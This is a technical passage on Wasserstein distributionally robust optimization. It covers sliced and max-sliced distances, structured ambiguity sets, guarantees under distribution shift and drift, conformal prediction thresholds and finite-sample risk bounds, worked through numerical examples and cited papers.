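Cao and colleagues use a sliced limit for a model's inputs and acknowledge that it has no finite-sample guarantee. They suggest enlarging the limit by an amount inversely proportional to N, the number of random directions, but the error from random directions shrinks only like 1/√N. Their printed formula also doesn't divide α by N. With 100 cases, 100 directions and α = 0.1, the division would raise the half-width from 0.136 to 0.204.

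The dimension of the data doesn't appear in the half-width, because each band only has to hold in one direction. The spread of the projected data need not grow with the dimension either. For example, if the components are uncorrelated with variance 1, v·X has variance 1 in every direction. Manole and colleagues point out that a band that held in all directions at once would widen with the dimension, but averaging over directions doesn't require such a band. The interval therefore shrinks at the one-dimensional rates, unlike the radius of an ordinary Wasserstein ball.

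### A shift in one of 100 coordinates

Let P have 100 independent standard normal components, and let Q be the same except that its first component has mean 1. The full Wasserstein distance between them is 1 at every order. Their projections onto a unit vector v differ by a shift of |v_1|, where v_1 is the first component of v. The squares of v's 100 components add up to 1, so |v_1| is usually around 0.1 or less.

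Noroozi (2026), in *A Lower Bound on the Sliced Wasserstein Comparison Constant for Translated Measures*, gives the exact order-1 value for a shift of length 1 in d dimensions:

SW_1 = 2Γ(d/2) / ( (d − 1) √π Γ((d − 1)/2) )

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The order-1 sliced distance is 0.5 in three dimensions and 0.08 in 100. The order-2 distance is 1/√d, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions. A loss equal to the first component rises by 1 on average, which is more than 12 times the order-1 sliced distance in 100 dimensions.

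The table gives 95% intervals at order 1 for idealised samples of 1,000 observations each, with δ = 0.1.

| Directions | True distance | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 100 random directions | 0.08 | 0 to 0.52 |
| First coordinate, when we check all 100 coordinates | 1 | 0.56 to 1.44 |
| First coordinate, chosen in advance | 1 | 0.70 to 1.30 |

An analyst who used 0.52 as the radius of an ordinary ball around P would exclude Q. With 10,000 observations in each sample, the limit falls to 0.22, further below the true distance of 1. Checking the 100 coordinates separately reveals the shift, even with bands of the same width, but only because the shift lies along a coordinate. If it were spread equally over all 100, each coordinate would move by only 0.1. Drawing more random directions helps little, because among 1,000 of them, the one closest to the first coordinate typically shows a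 shift of about 0.33.

Multiplying the sliced distance by 12.5 would correct the result for this example, but no fixed multiple works for every pair of distributions. For distributions within a ball of radius R, Carlier, Figalli and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp comparisons between sliced and standard 1-Wasserstein distances*, prove that

W_1(P, Q) ≤ c_d R^(1−1/d) SW_1(P, Q)^(1/d)

The exponent 1/d is the best possible in three or more dimensions. In 100 dimensions, halving the bound on W_1 requires a sliced distance about 10³⁰ times smaller. The proof gives no value for c_d, but Noroozi uses shifts to bound it from below. In 100 dimensions, shifting a point mass across the whole ball shows that c_d is at least 2.04. Even if c_d were 2.04, the sliced distance would have to fall to about 10⁻³¹ R before the bound on W_1 fell to R, half the diameter of the ball.

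Niles-Weed and Shkrob (2026), in *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances*, find an exception when one distribution consists of separate points and an optimal plan sends all mass to the nearest of them. In that case, W_r is at most a constant times √d K SW_r, where K is at most the number of points. An empirical distribution consists of separate points, but the bound seldom gives a usable radius. Each observation must receive exactly 1/n of the mass, so some mass usually has to go to an observation other than the nearest, and K can also be as large as n.

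### The largest distance over all directions

The max-sliced distance takes the largest one-dimensional distance instead of the average. In the example it is 1, because the first coordinate is one of the directions.

This distance controls every loss that depends on a linear score. Suppose the loss is g(θ·x), where the slope of g is at most L. Write θ as its length ‖θ‖ times a direction v. The loss then changes by at most L‖θ‖ when v·x changes by 1, so the one-dimensional slope bound gives

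|R(θ, Q) − R(θ, P)| ≤ L ‖θ‖ W_1(P_v, Q_v) ≤ L ‖θ‖ × (max-sliced distance of order 1)

The last expression covers every direction, so the bound holds for all θ at once, including one chosen from the data.

The max-sliced distance still doesn't control losses of other kinds. Bobkov and Götze proved that W_1 is at most a constant times the max-sliced distance to the power 2/(d + 2), and Niles-Weed and Shkrob showed that no larger exponent is possible. In 100 dimensions the exponent is 1/51, so halving the bound on W_1 requires a max-sliced distance about 2 × 10¹⁵ times smaller.

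They prove this with pairs of distributions made of many thin discs facing in different directions. Within each disc, the two distributions differ by a small rearrangement of mass across its thickness. Projecting onto the disc's axis shows the rearrangement, but projecting onto a line at another angle blurs it. Each direction lines up with only a few discs, so no projection shows more than a small part of the total difference. A function of one linear score therefore can't detect the whole difference, although a loss that responds to each disc separately would.

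### A max-sliced ball for linear prediction

Montiel Olea, Rush and colleagues (2022), in *The out-of-sample prediction error of the square-root-LASSO and related estimators*, use this idea to predict an outcome Y by θ·X. They compare the distributions of the prediction error Y − θ·X under P and Q. In their main example the distance is

sup over θ of W_2(error under P, error under Q) / (1 + ‖θ‖₁)

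where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. For a ball of radius ε around the sample, the largest root-mean-square error is exactly

(root-mean-square error on the sample) + ε(1 + ‖θ‖₁)

Let e be an observation's prediction error and s the root-mean-square error on the sample. By the triangle inequality, no distribution in the ball has a root-mean-square error above s + ε(1 + ‖θ‖₁). We can attain this bound by adding c = εe/s to each observation's outcome, subtracting c from each feature with a positive coefficient, and adding c to each feature with a negative one. The error becomes e + c(1 + ‖θ‖₁), which is e multiplied by 1 + ε(1 + ‖θ‖₁)/s. Minimising the worst case over θ gives the square-root LASSO, an established regression method that penalises ‖θ‖₁.

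No variable moves by more than |c|, and the root-mean-square of c is ε. So if we measure distance by the largest coordinate difference, the worst-case distribution also lies in the ordinary Wasserstein ball of radius ε. The max-sliced ball contains this ball, so both give the same worst-case error for every linear predictor. But the max-sliced ball can contain P at a much smaller radius. For bounded data and fixed d, the required radius shrinks like n^(−1/(2r)) at order r, and the dimension affects only the constant.

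With d features and data of diameter D, Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that the following radius has coverage 1 − α:

D × [ (180√(d + 2) + √(2 log(1/α))) / √n ]^(1/r)

With ten features, this exceeds D until n reaches about 390,000, so at smaller sample sizes the ball contains every distribution on the known range. Their simulations instead use a large-sample formula, which replaces the expression in round brackets with 1.36 at 95% confidence. They simulated ten features spread uniformly between 0 and 10, and an outcome equal to the first feature plus noise between −1 and 1, with a root-mean-square of 0.58 for the noise.

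They measure D as a straight-line distance, which gives 33.8. Their theorem also allows D to be measured as the largest coordinate difference, which is only 12. The table shows the effect at order 2 and n = 2,500. Its third column gives the bound on the root-mean-square error of the true coefficients.

| Basis for the radius | Radius | Bound on the error | Observations needed before the method uses any feature |
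|---|---|---|---|
| Large-sample formula, D = 33.8 | 5.6 | 11.7 | 2,200 |
| Large-sample formula, D = 12 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 35 |
| Proved finite-sample formula, D = 12 | 42 | 85 | 7.3 million |

The usual penalty for the square-root LASSO corresponds to a radius of 0.32 here, but it isn't chosen to make the ball contain P. Montiel Olea and colleagues tested the error bound on data they had altered by the worst-case perturbation for their own radius of 5.6. The bound held with a radius of 5.6 and failed with 0.32, as expected after such a large alteration.

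Better constants may be possible. For data in a ball of fixed radius, *Sharp bounds for max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (2024) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the expected order-1 distance between sample and population, and neither depends on the dimension. Both contain an unspecified constant, so they don't give a numerical radius for the ambiguity set. The dimension can also enter through the size of the ball, since a cube with sides of length 1 has diameter √d.

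### Vectors with independent parts

If the components of X are independent, we can estimate their distributions separately and multiply them. In *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023) put a Wasserstein ball around the sample distribution of each component. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution with independent components whose distributions each lie in the corresponding ball. The components' sampling errors are independent, so the set contains P with probability at least the product of the balls' confidence levels.

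With ten components, each between 0 and 1, and 1,000 observations, each ball needs a confidence level of 99.49% to give 95% confidence overall. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality then gives each ball an order-1 radius of 0.055. With 100 components the radius would be only 0.064. If we measure distance by the largest coordinate difference, the distance between two distributions with independent components is at most the sum of the component distances. The ten-dimensional set therefore lies within 0.55 of its centre. With a million observations, this bound falls to 0.017, whereas an ordinary ball around the sample would need a radius of at least 0.11 to contain a uniform P.

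The improvement comes from centring the set on every combination of observed components instead of on the n observed vectors. With 1,000 observations of ten components, there are 10³⁰ combinations, which fill the cube far more densely. The components can also be vectors. If each has more than 2r dimensions, the radius shrinks like n^(−1/k), where k is the dimension of the largest component. For ten independent components of three dimensions each, the order-1 rate is n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/30).

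The independence requirement makes optimisation harder because the set is not convex, since a mixture of two distributions with independent components usually has dependent ones. Chaouach and colleagues derive a dual problem, with a separate multiplier for each component's transport limit, when the loss is a sum of functions of single components or a product of non-negative ones. For other losses, they use a larger convex set that also admits dependent components but limits the transport cost in each component separately. This larger set has at least the same coverage, but its centre is still the set of all combinations, so an exact calculation for a general loss may involve an average over 10³⁰ points.

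Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure*, 2025) require all components to have the same distribution as well. They approximate the resulting non-convex problem by a sequence of convex ones, whose values converge to that of the original problem under suitable conditions. When components share a distribution, we can also pool their observations. In the ten-component example, this gives 10,000 observations of a single distribution and reduces the radius from 0.055 to 0.014.

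These gains depend on the independence assumption. Suppose a courier's customer cancels an order only if both of its parcels arrive late, and each parcel is late 10% of the time. If the delays are independent, the cancellation rate is 1%. If storms cause every delay and always hold up both parcels, it is 10%. As data accumulate, the worst case over distributions with independent components approaches 1%, even if the parcels in the sample are always late together. The assumption matters less if the courier pays compensation for each late parcel separately, because the expected cost is then a sum that depends only on the component distributions. The bound then holds even when the delays are dependent, provided that the error probabilities of the component balls add up to at most α.

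## Risk guarantees when the deployment distribution has shifted

A confidence radius for the training distribution P does not by itself protect against the deployment distribution Q. For example, with 1,000 training values between 0 and 1, the 95% radius at order 1 is 0.043. Suppose Q is P shifted up by 0.1. Whenever P is within 0.043 of the empirical distribution, Q is at least 0.1 − 0.043 = 0.057 from the empirical distribution, by the triangle inequality. The ball therefore excludes Q with probability at least 95%.

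The risk bound fails too. If the loss is x itself, the worst-case risk is the sample mean plus 0.043, while the mean under Q is 0.1 above the mean under P. The bound therefore holds only if the sample mean exceeds the mean under P by at least 0.057, which occurs in fewer than 0.2% of samples. With 100 observations, the radius would be 0.136 and the ball would usually contain Q, but this protection disappears as the sample grows because the radius shrinks.

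### Assuming a limit on the shift

Suppose we are willing to assume that W_r(P, Q) is at most some number ρ, the shift budget. If ε_n is the sampling radius, then

W_r(P_n, Q) ≤ ε_n + ρ with probability at least 1 − α

and the coverage argument bounds R(θ, Q) by the worst-case risk at radius ε_n + ρ, for every θ. Iutzeler and Mazoyer (2025), in *Risk-controlling Prediction with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, put the same result the other way round: a ball larger than the sampling radius tolerates any shift up to the difference.

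In the example, a budget of 0.1 raises the radius to 0.143, of which only the 0.043 for sampling error shrinks with more training data. Without a budget, the courier needed 95 observations to bring the radius below 2.1 days, the point at which a 6-day promise becomes better than a 15-day one. A budget of 2 days leaves only 0.1 for sampling error, so the courier needs about 41,500 observations. With a budget above 2.1 days, no amount of data from P can justify the 6-day promise.

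The 95% confidence covers only sampling error. If ρ is smaller than the actual shift, the guarantee can fail, and the calculation doesn't measure how often. An analyst with no basis for choosing ρ can instead calculate the largest shift for which the risk stays acceptable. Suppose the average loss on the 1,000 values is 0.30, the steepest slope of the loss is 1, the allowance for sampling error is 0.043 and the highest acceptable risk is 0.45. Then, with 95% confidence, the risk stays acceptable for any shift up to 0.45 − 0.30 − 0.043 = 0.107. Somebody who knows the application can judge whether a larger shift is plausible.

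Other bounds on the risk under P extend in the same way. PAC-Bayesian bounds, for example, apply to a decision drawn at random from a distribution that the analyst chooses after seeing the data. They bound its average risk by its average loss on the sample plus a margin that grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the chosen distribution from one fixed in advance. If every decision's loss has slope at most L, an order-1 budget of ρ adds Lρ to this bound. The margin doesn't require a ball that contains P, so it avoids the slow rates of such balls in high dimensions, but the budget is still an assumption.

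### Replacing the budget with data from Q

Given m observations from the deployment distribution Q, an upper confidence limit on the Wasserstein distance from the training sample P_n to Q can replace an assumed shift budget. For 1,000 deployment values spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1, the 95% limit was 0.143. A Wasserstein ball of that radius around P_n gives a risk guarantee for Q with 95% confidence.

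But anyone who can compute this limit can also centre a ball on Q_m, which gives a risk bound at least as tight. Let c be the distance between the two samples and ε_m the sampling radius for Q. By the triangle inequality, the ball of radius ε_m around Q_m lies inside the ball of radius c + ε_m around P_n. Both balls contain Q whenever W_r(Q_m, Q) ≤ ε_m, so they offer the same confidence, and the supremum over the smaller ball can't be larger.

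In the example, the ball around Q_m has radius 0.043 and the ball around P_n has radius 0.143. If the loss is x, the bounds are 0.6 + 0.043 and 0.5 + 0.143, which both equal 0.643. They agree because the shift raises this loss. If the loss is 2 − x, the shift lowers it, and the bounds are 1.4 + 0.043 = 1.443 for Q_m and 1.5 + 0.143 = 1.643 for P_n. The bound for P_n is larger because its ball also includes a shift of the same size in the opposite direction, which the deployment data rule out.

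Quantile bands sometimes give a tighter limit than c + ε_m on the distance from P_n to Q. This limit is the largest gap between the training quantiles and the band for Q, so every distribution inside the band is within that distance of P_n. The training-centred ball with this radius therefore contains the whole band, and using the band itself as the ambiguity set is again at least as good.

Even when m is small, a million training observations don't improve the guarantee if our only link between P and Q is the distance we estimated from Q_m. They help if we also have a shift budget. With 1,000 training values, 50 deployment values and a budget of 0.1, the 97.5% confidence ball around P_n has radius 0.147 and the one around Q_m has radius 0.209. The ball around Q_m becomes the smaller one at 102 deployment values. Q lies in both balls with 95% confidence, so we can also use their intersection.

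*Don't Look Back in Anger* (Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann, 2025) reviews earlier work on such intersections. Taşkesen and colleagues used them for least-squares prediction with two data sources, and Rychener and colleagues extended them to any number of sources. The optimisation problem is NP-hard in general but solvable in polynomial time if either the number of sources or the dimension of the data is fixed.

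### Deployment data without outcomes

The argument for the deployment-centred ball assumes that the observations from Q contain everything the loss depends on, which is often untrue. A hospital that buys a risk model can compute scores for its own patients on the first day, but may wait months for the outcomes and usually can't retrain the model. An upper bound on the distance between the two score distributions is useful here, and the one-dimensional methods can give one because the model is fixed in advance.

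Let S be the score, and let g_P(s) and g_Q(s) be the expected loss among patients with score s at the old and new hospitals. Then

R(θ, Q) − R(θ, P) = E_Q[ g_Q(S) − g_P(S) ] + ( E_Q[g_P(S)] − E_P[g_P(S)] )

If g_P has slope at most L, the second part is at most L times the order-1 distance between the score distributions. The unlabelled data don't limit the first part. We can drop it only by assuming that patients with the same score have the same expected loss at both hospitals. If a new strain of a disease doubles the death rate at every score, the score distributions can be identical while the losses differ greatly.

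This assumption is stronger than the usual definition of covariate shift, in which the features change but the outcomes given all the features do not. Patients with the same score can have different risks, and the new hospital may have more of the riskier patients. An analyst who expects the loss at a given score to change by at most some amount can add that amount to the bound.

Suppose the vendor has shown with 97.5% confidence that the average loss under P is at most 0.14, and the hospital finds with 97.5% confidence that the score distributions are at most 0.12 apart. If g_P has slope at most 0.5, the average loss at the hospital is at most 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.20 with 95% confidence. If we knew g_P exactly, we could average it over the hospital's scores without needing the distance.

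The limit on the distance may be a trimmed one. Let U be that limit at order 1, with a fraction δ trimmed from each tail. It controls the average loss over the middle levels of the score but says nothing about the rest. For losses between 0 and M, we can assume the worst there:

R(θ, Q) ≤ R(θ, P) + (1 − 2δ) L U + 2δM

With δ = 0.05, U = 0.194 and L = M = 1, the bound allows an increase of 0.275. Even with U = 0, it would allow 0.1. If the loss is unbounded above, a trimmed limit does not bound the mean, and we need one of the tail corrections.

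### Data from a distribution that drifts

In many problems the distribution P changes over time. For example, demand may shift a little each week, and we may have one observation from each past week when making a decision for next week. Keehan and colleagues assume that successive distributions are at most η apart in W_∞, so we can turn one week's distribution into the next week's without moving any mass by more than η. An observation that is k weeks old then comes from a distribution within kη of next week's.

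They put a Wasserstein ball around a weighted sample, with weight w_k on the observation of age k. Two numbers describe the weights. The effective sample size is N = 1/Σw_k², which equals s if s observations have equal weights. The average age of order r is

D = ( Σ w_k k^r )^(1/r)

For bounded data in d dimensions and observations that are independent given their distributions, the probability that next week's distribution lies outside the ball of radius ε is at most

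exp( −c₁ N [ (ε − ηD)^r − c₂ N^(−q) ]² )

as long as the terms in brackets are positive. Here q is the smaller of r/d and 1/2, or slightly less. The proof pairs each old observation with an imaginary one from next week's distribution, at most kη away. Replacing the real observations by the imaginary ones changes the distance to the target by at most ηD, and what remains is a sampling problem without drift.

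Including older data increases both N and D, so the best weights balance the two. Keehan and colleagues choose weights that maximise N(ε − ηD)^(2r), the exponent of a simpler form of the bound for larger radii. These weights equal a₁ − a₂k^r for recent observations and zero for older ones. At order r = 1, they decrease linearly with age and reach zero at age ε/η. The table compares weighting schemes for ε/η = 30. It uses Keehan and colleagues' formulas for exponential smoothing and for the best window, which weights recent observations equally and ignores the rest.

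| Weights at order 1 | Effective sample size | Average age | Exponent compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling linearly over the last 29 observations | 22.1 | 10.3 | 100% |
| Equal on the last 20 | 20 | 10.5 | 89% |
| Exponential smoothing, 9.7% on the newest | 19.7 | 10.3 | 89% |
| Equal on the last 100 | 100 | 50.5 | no guarantee |

The simple schemes lose little if their parameters suit the drift, while averaging over a long history loses the guarantee altogether.

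The constants c₁ and c₂ are unspecified, but for single numbers between 0 and 1 we can combine the pairing argument with the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. A window of s observations then has the 95% radius

1.36/√s + η(s + 1)/2

For a drift rate of η = 0.001, the best window is about 123 observations and gives a radius of 0.18. Collecting a longer history doesn't help, since a window of 1,000 would give a radius of 0.54. With the best window, the radius is about 1.84 η^(1/3), so halving it requires drift to be eight times slower.

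Keehan and colleagues also report a radius of order η^(1/3) for slow drift, in any dimension. But their formula has a second term of order η^(2q/3), which shrinks more slowly and so dominates when q is below 1/2. A longer window improves this rate, but in ten dimensions the bound still gives a radius of order η^(1/11), so the drift must be about 2,000 times slower to halve the radius.

An alternative to this approach is to intersect one ball per observation. Each ball is centred on a single observation, so its sampling radius never shrinks. Even if there is no drift and the data never vary, the intersection doesn't shrink to the true distribution as observations accumulate.

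In simulations by Keehan and colleagues, a newsvendor faces 1,000 potential customers whose probability of buying follows a random walk. Unmet demand costs four times as much per unit as leftover stock. They tuned each method's parameters on the last 30 of 100 periods and compared average costs over 1,000 simulations, but did not measure coverage. With little drift, equal weights on all past data performed best and the intersection of balls worst. With strong drift, equal weights performed worst and the weighted ball best. Smoothing without robustness did slightly better than the weighted ball when drift was slow, which Keehan and colleagues attribute to its having one parameter to tune instead of two.

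### Prediction sets and the conformal quantile

Some users want a set of predictions that contains the right answer 90% of the time, rather than a bound on expected loss. Conformal prediction provides such sets for any model. It uses n calibration cases that the model hasn't seen and scores how badly the model did on each, for example by the absolute error. If a new case comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. With nine calibration cases, the new error exceeds all nine with probability at most 1/10, so the prediction plus or minus the largest of those errors covers the outcome at least 90% of the time.

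That 90% is an average over calibration samples. Some samples give a threshold that is too low and others one that is too high. A stronger guarantee has two levels: with probability 1 − α over calibration samples, the threshold covers at least a share 1 − a of new cases, where a is the permitted miss rate. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare two ways to get it:

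- Conformal prediction raises the level. Its simplest threshold is roughly the sample quantile at 1 − a + √(log(1/α)/(2n)), which is the upper curve of the one-sided quantile band at a single level.
- The robust method raises the value. It takes the sample quantile at 1 − a and adds the radius of a W_∞ ball that contains P. Since W_∞ is the largest gap between two quantile functions, no distribution in the ball has a higher quantile at that level.

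As with sampling errors in quantiles, dividing by the density of the scores converts a change in level into a change in value. The conformal correction therefore depends on the density near the relevant quantile. The W_∞ ball must hold at every level, so its proved radius is the two-sided half-width b_n divided by the lowest density in the range. This radius is always the larger correction, and computing it requires knowing that lowest density. But the robust threshold covers every distribution in the ball and is finite for any sample size. For a = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the simplest conformal threshold is infinite below 170 observations, while a version based on exact binomial probabilities is finite from 29.

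Long and colleagues tested the methods on image classification (ImageNet), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and predicting a vehicle's position six seconds ahead (nuScenes). They used 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 random splits and a = α = 0.1. The table gives the average size of the prediction set and, in brackets, the share of calibration samples that achieved at least 90% coverage. The target for that share is 90%.

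| Method | ImageNet, labels out of 1,000 | MMLU, options out of 4 | nuScenes, radius in metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 1.8 (55%) | 1.76 (56%) | 24.0 (55%) |
| Exact binomial level | 2.0 (90%) | 1.84 (89%) | 24.8 (89%) |
| Simplest level correction | 2.7 (100%) | 2.04 (100%) | 26.8 (100%) |
| Robust, smaller radius | 2.3 (91%) | 1.93 (89%) | 24.9 (93%) |
| Robust, larger radius | 3.0 (97%) | 2.07 (96%) | 26.9 (100%) |

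The robust radii were chosen by hand, so these rows don't test a radius backed by a proof. The set sizes also exclude trials in which the robust threshold exceeded 1. Scores on the first two tasks can't be higher than 1, so in those trials the set included every answer. With the larger radius, this happened in 6% of trials on ImageNet and 16% on MMLU. Including those trials raises the average ImageNet set from 3 labels to 63. Scores measured as distances in metres have no upper limit, and with those scores the two approaches perform about equally well.

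### Thresholds for a shifted distribution

If the scores under P and Q are at most ρ apart in W_∞, adding ρ to either threshold preserves the guarantee. We can turn one score distribution into the other without moving any score by more than ρ, so the share of scores below t + ρ under Q is at least the share below t under P. Long and colleagues also treat a Lévy-Prokhorov shift, in which a share p of the mass may move any distance. Raising the level by p as well then preserves the guarantee.

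A finite-order Wasserstein bound also gives coverage guarantees for prediction sets. If W_r(P, Q) ≤ ρ, the share of mass that has to move farther than t is at most (ρ/t)^r, since otherwise the transport cost would exceed ρ^r. With r = 1 and ρ = 0.5 metres, at most 5% of the errors can grow by more than 10 metres. To cover at least 90% of errors under Q, we can take a threshold that covers 95% under P and add 10 metres.

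On nuScenes, Long and colleagues calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on turning vehicles. The 90% quantile of the error was 20.2 metres for the vehicles driving straight and 29.7 metres for those turning.

| Method | Allowance for the shift | Coverage on turning vehicles | Radius (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | none | 67% | 20.3 |
| Conformal, simplest level correction | 8 m | 92% | 31.1 |
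| Robust | 8 m | 92% | 31.5 |
| Conformal, simplest level correction | 5 m and 5% of mass | 97% | 36.7 |
| Robust | 5 m and 5% of mass | 94% | 33.1 |

The corrections seem to work, but the 8-metre budget is too small. The two 90% quantiles are 9.5 metres apart, so the W_∞ distance is at least 9.5 metres and the theorem doesn't apply. The threshold was high enough only because the allowance for sampling error added about 3 metres. With unlimited calibration data, the conformal threshold would fall to 28.2 metres, below the 29.7 needed for 90% coverage. As in the example at the start of this section, the small sample hid the lack of protection against the shift.

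Long and colleagues calibrated on clean images and tested on corrupted ones. Under the mildest motion blur, ordinary conformal prediction covered 87% of cases. Allowing for a change of 0.002 in the scores and 2% of the probability mass raised conformal coverage to 96%, with a median of 6.8 labels per image. The robust method with the same allowance covered 97%, but in 34% of trials its sets contained all 1,000 labels. They had chosen the allowance so that an earlier method would reach 90% coverage at the mildest corruption, and it was not enough at higher severities.

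These guarantees do not specify how to estimate the shift budget from data. Labelled cases from Q would make the budget unnecessary, for the same reason that a ball around Q_m is better than an enlarged ball around P_n. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, 29 labelled deployment cases are enough to give a finite threshold with no assumption about the shift.

### Training a model to resist the shift

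Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use the distance during training. Let τ be the conformal threshold. The coverage gap is the difference between the shares of scores below τ under P and Q. If the density of the scores under P never exceeds K, then

coverage gap ≤ √( 2K W_1 )

where W_1 is the distance between the two score distributions. The reason is geometric. If the two distribution functions differ by g at τ, the one for P can't close the gap faster than its slope K allows, so the area between them contains a triangle of height g and base g/K. That area is W_1, which is therefore at least g²/(2K).

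Because of the square root, this bound guarantees little unless W_1 is very small. With K = 1, keeping the gap below 5 percentage points requires W_1 ≤ 0.00125, while the sampling radius for 1,000 scores between 0 and 1 is 0.043. If we have 1,000 labelled scores from Q, we can instead use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality to estimate the coverage at τ directly, to within 4.3 percentage points. W_1 still works well as a quantity to minimise, since its rank correlation with the average coverage gap was between 0.57 and 0.90 on six data sets.

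Xu and colleagues split the distance between the score distributions into a part caused by the change in features and a part caused by the change in how outcomes depend on those features. They handle the first by reweighting the calibration cases to resemble the deployment features, and the second by adding the remaining distance to the training objective as a penalty. They apply the penalty to each training source separately because the deployment data are an unknown mixture of several such sources.

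The data sets cover aerofoil noise, traffic speeds in three areas, and flu cases in the United States and Japan. Over target coverages from 10% to 90%, the average coverage gap was 3.2%, and the prediction sets were 37% smaller than those of a method that prepares for the worst mixture. These sets were larger than those of ordinary conformal prediction, because the penalty makes the model less accurate. On the Seattle traffic data, reweighting increased the distance, because the change in features had been offsetting the other change.

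The new method guarantees only the target coverage minus the largest gap among the training sources, whereas the worst-case method guarantees the full target, so their set sizes are not quite comparable. When Xu and colleagues set the worst-case method to the lower level, the new method's average reduction in set size fell to 27%. Its sets were about the same size as the worst-case sets on the Seattle data and larger on the aerofoil data.

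### Controlling the worst-case miss rate

Iutzeler and Mazoyer widen a prediction interval until its worst-case miss rate over a Wasserstein ball of order 2 is at most a. If only the outcomes can move, the worst case comes from pushing the observations nearest the edge of the interval just outside it, until the shifted distribution reaches the boundary of the ball.

Suppose ten past errors are 1, 2, …, 10 and the interval is ±12. At radius 1, the squared displacements may add up to 10. Moving the largest error out of the interval uses 2² = 4 of this total. Moving the next would use 3² = 9, but only 6 remains, so only two thirds of its probability mass can be moved. The worst-case miss rate is therefore 1.67/10, or about 17%, although no past error lies outside the interval. Reducing it to 10% requires widening the interval to about ±13.2.

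If the ball contains Q, the guarantee holds for every interval and every model at once, so the same data can be used for training and calibration. In a test with 200 observations, fitting a curve by directly minimising the worst-case miss rate gave lower miss rates at every interval width than fitting by least squares first, though the curve described the data less well.

One test of the effect of shift used synthetic regression data with five features, 250 calibration cases, a target of 90% coverage with 95% confidence, and 100 repetitions. The shift was created by adding noise to the features and raising the mean of one of them. Its size was estimated at 0.612 and the sampling radius at 0.894, which together require a radius of about 1.51. A radius of 0.5 was too small even without the shift, a radius of 1 was enough only without it, and a radius of 2 was enough in both cases. Intervals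 based on Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities also kept their coverage after the shift, because they were already very wide.

The pattern agrees with the rule that the two radii add, but neither number is exact. The 0.612 is the root-mean-square distance the points moved, which is only an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. The data generator produces standard normal features, for which the Wasserstein distance between the two feature distributions is about 0.26. The 0.894 comes from a 1/√n rule with a constant chosen by hand, whereas the paper's proved radius comes from the Fournier-Guillin inequality, which has a slow rate and unspecified constants.

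## Whether the ambiguity set must contain the true distribution

The main objection to choosing the radius for coverage is that a ball containing P also accounts for losses nobody wants to minimise, so it has to be very large in high dimensions. A valid risk bound only requires R_ε(θ) to be at least R(θ, P) for the decisions under consideration. For suitable families of losses, a radius of order n^(−1/2) achieves this in any dimension, even when the ball almost never contains P.

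### From one loss to a family of losses

Gao, in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, first considers a single loss with slope at most L. The main assumption is a transportation-information inequality, which requires a constant τ such that

W_1(P′, P) ≤ √( τ KL(P′, P) ) for every distribution P′

The inequality means that a distribution far from P must also be easy to distinguish from P statistically. If no two possible values are more than D apart, it holds with τ = D²/2. Gao uses 2D², which doubles the radius. For unbounded data, the inequality holds for some τ exactly when E[exp(a|X|²)] is finite for some a > 0. The normal distribution meets this condition, but the exponential distribution doesn't.

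Suppose the sample average of the loss falls short of its true mean by s. Chernoff's bound limits the probability of this to exp(−nk), where k is the smallest KL(P′, P) among distributions P′ whose expected loss is at least s too low. By the slope bound, every such P′ is at least s/L away from P, so k is at least s²/(L²τ). Setting the resulting probability equal to α gives, with probability at least 1 − α,

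R(θ, P) ≤ R(θ, P_n) + L √( τ log(1/α) / n )

When the slope bound is exact, the right-hand side is the worst-case risk for an order-1 ball of radius √(τ log(1/α)/n). The dimension can affect this radius only through τ.

This covers one decision fixed in advance. To cover a whole family, Gao places a grid over the possible θ so that each lies within 1/n of a grid point, and applies the union bound to the grid. With k parameters in a set of diameter B, the radius becomes

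√( τ [log(1/α) + k log(1 + 2Bn)] / n )

The gaps between grid points add a remainder to the risk bound. If changing θ by one unit never changes the loss by more than 1, the remainder is 3/n. The guarantee then holds for every θ in the set at once, with probability at least 1 − α − 1/n.

The table gives 95% radii at order 1 for ten variables between 0 and 1, with D = B = 1. The confidence for the last row is lower by 1/n.

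| Requirement | 1,000 observations | 1,000,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Ball contains P: radius that suffices | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Ball contains P: no valid radius is below | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Risk bound for one fixed decision | 0.039 | 0.0012 |
| Risk bound for a family with ten parameters | 0.20 | 0.0086 |

If the opponent's choices are restricted, the worst-case risk can be lower than the average loss plus the penalty. The guarantee for that sum still holds, but it no longer automatically extends to the worst-case risk. This happens in a newsvendor problem where the order depends on observed features, because demand can't be negative. Gao restores the guarantee by multiplying the radius by the ratio of the larger unit cost to the smaller one, so if unmet demand costs four times as much as leftover stock, the radius becomes four times as large.

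For linear predictors, a finer argument removes the radius's explicit dependence on the number of parameters. The radius still depends on a bound on E[exp(a‖X‖²)], where ‖X‖ is the length of the feature vector. This bound grows as we add features with variance 1, so the radius is independent of dimension only if the features are scaled so that the bound does not grow with their number.

At order 2, the penalty uses the root-mean-square slope instead of the steepest slope, so it is never larger. But P must satisfy the transportation-information inequality with W_2 in place of W_1, which rules out a distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 1. Moving a small mass e from one point to the other gives W_2 = √e, while the square root of the divergence is about 1.4e. The ratio of the two grows without bound as e shrinks, so no constant τ works.

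### Removing the remainder

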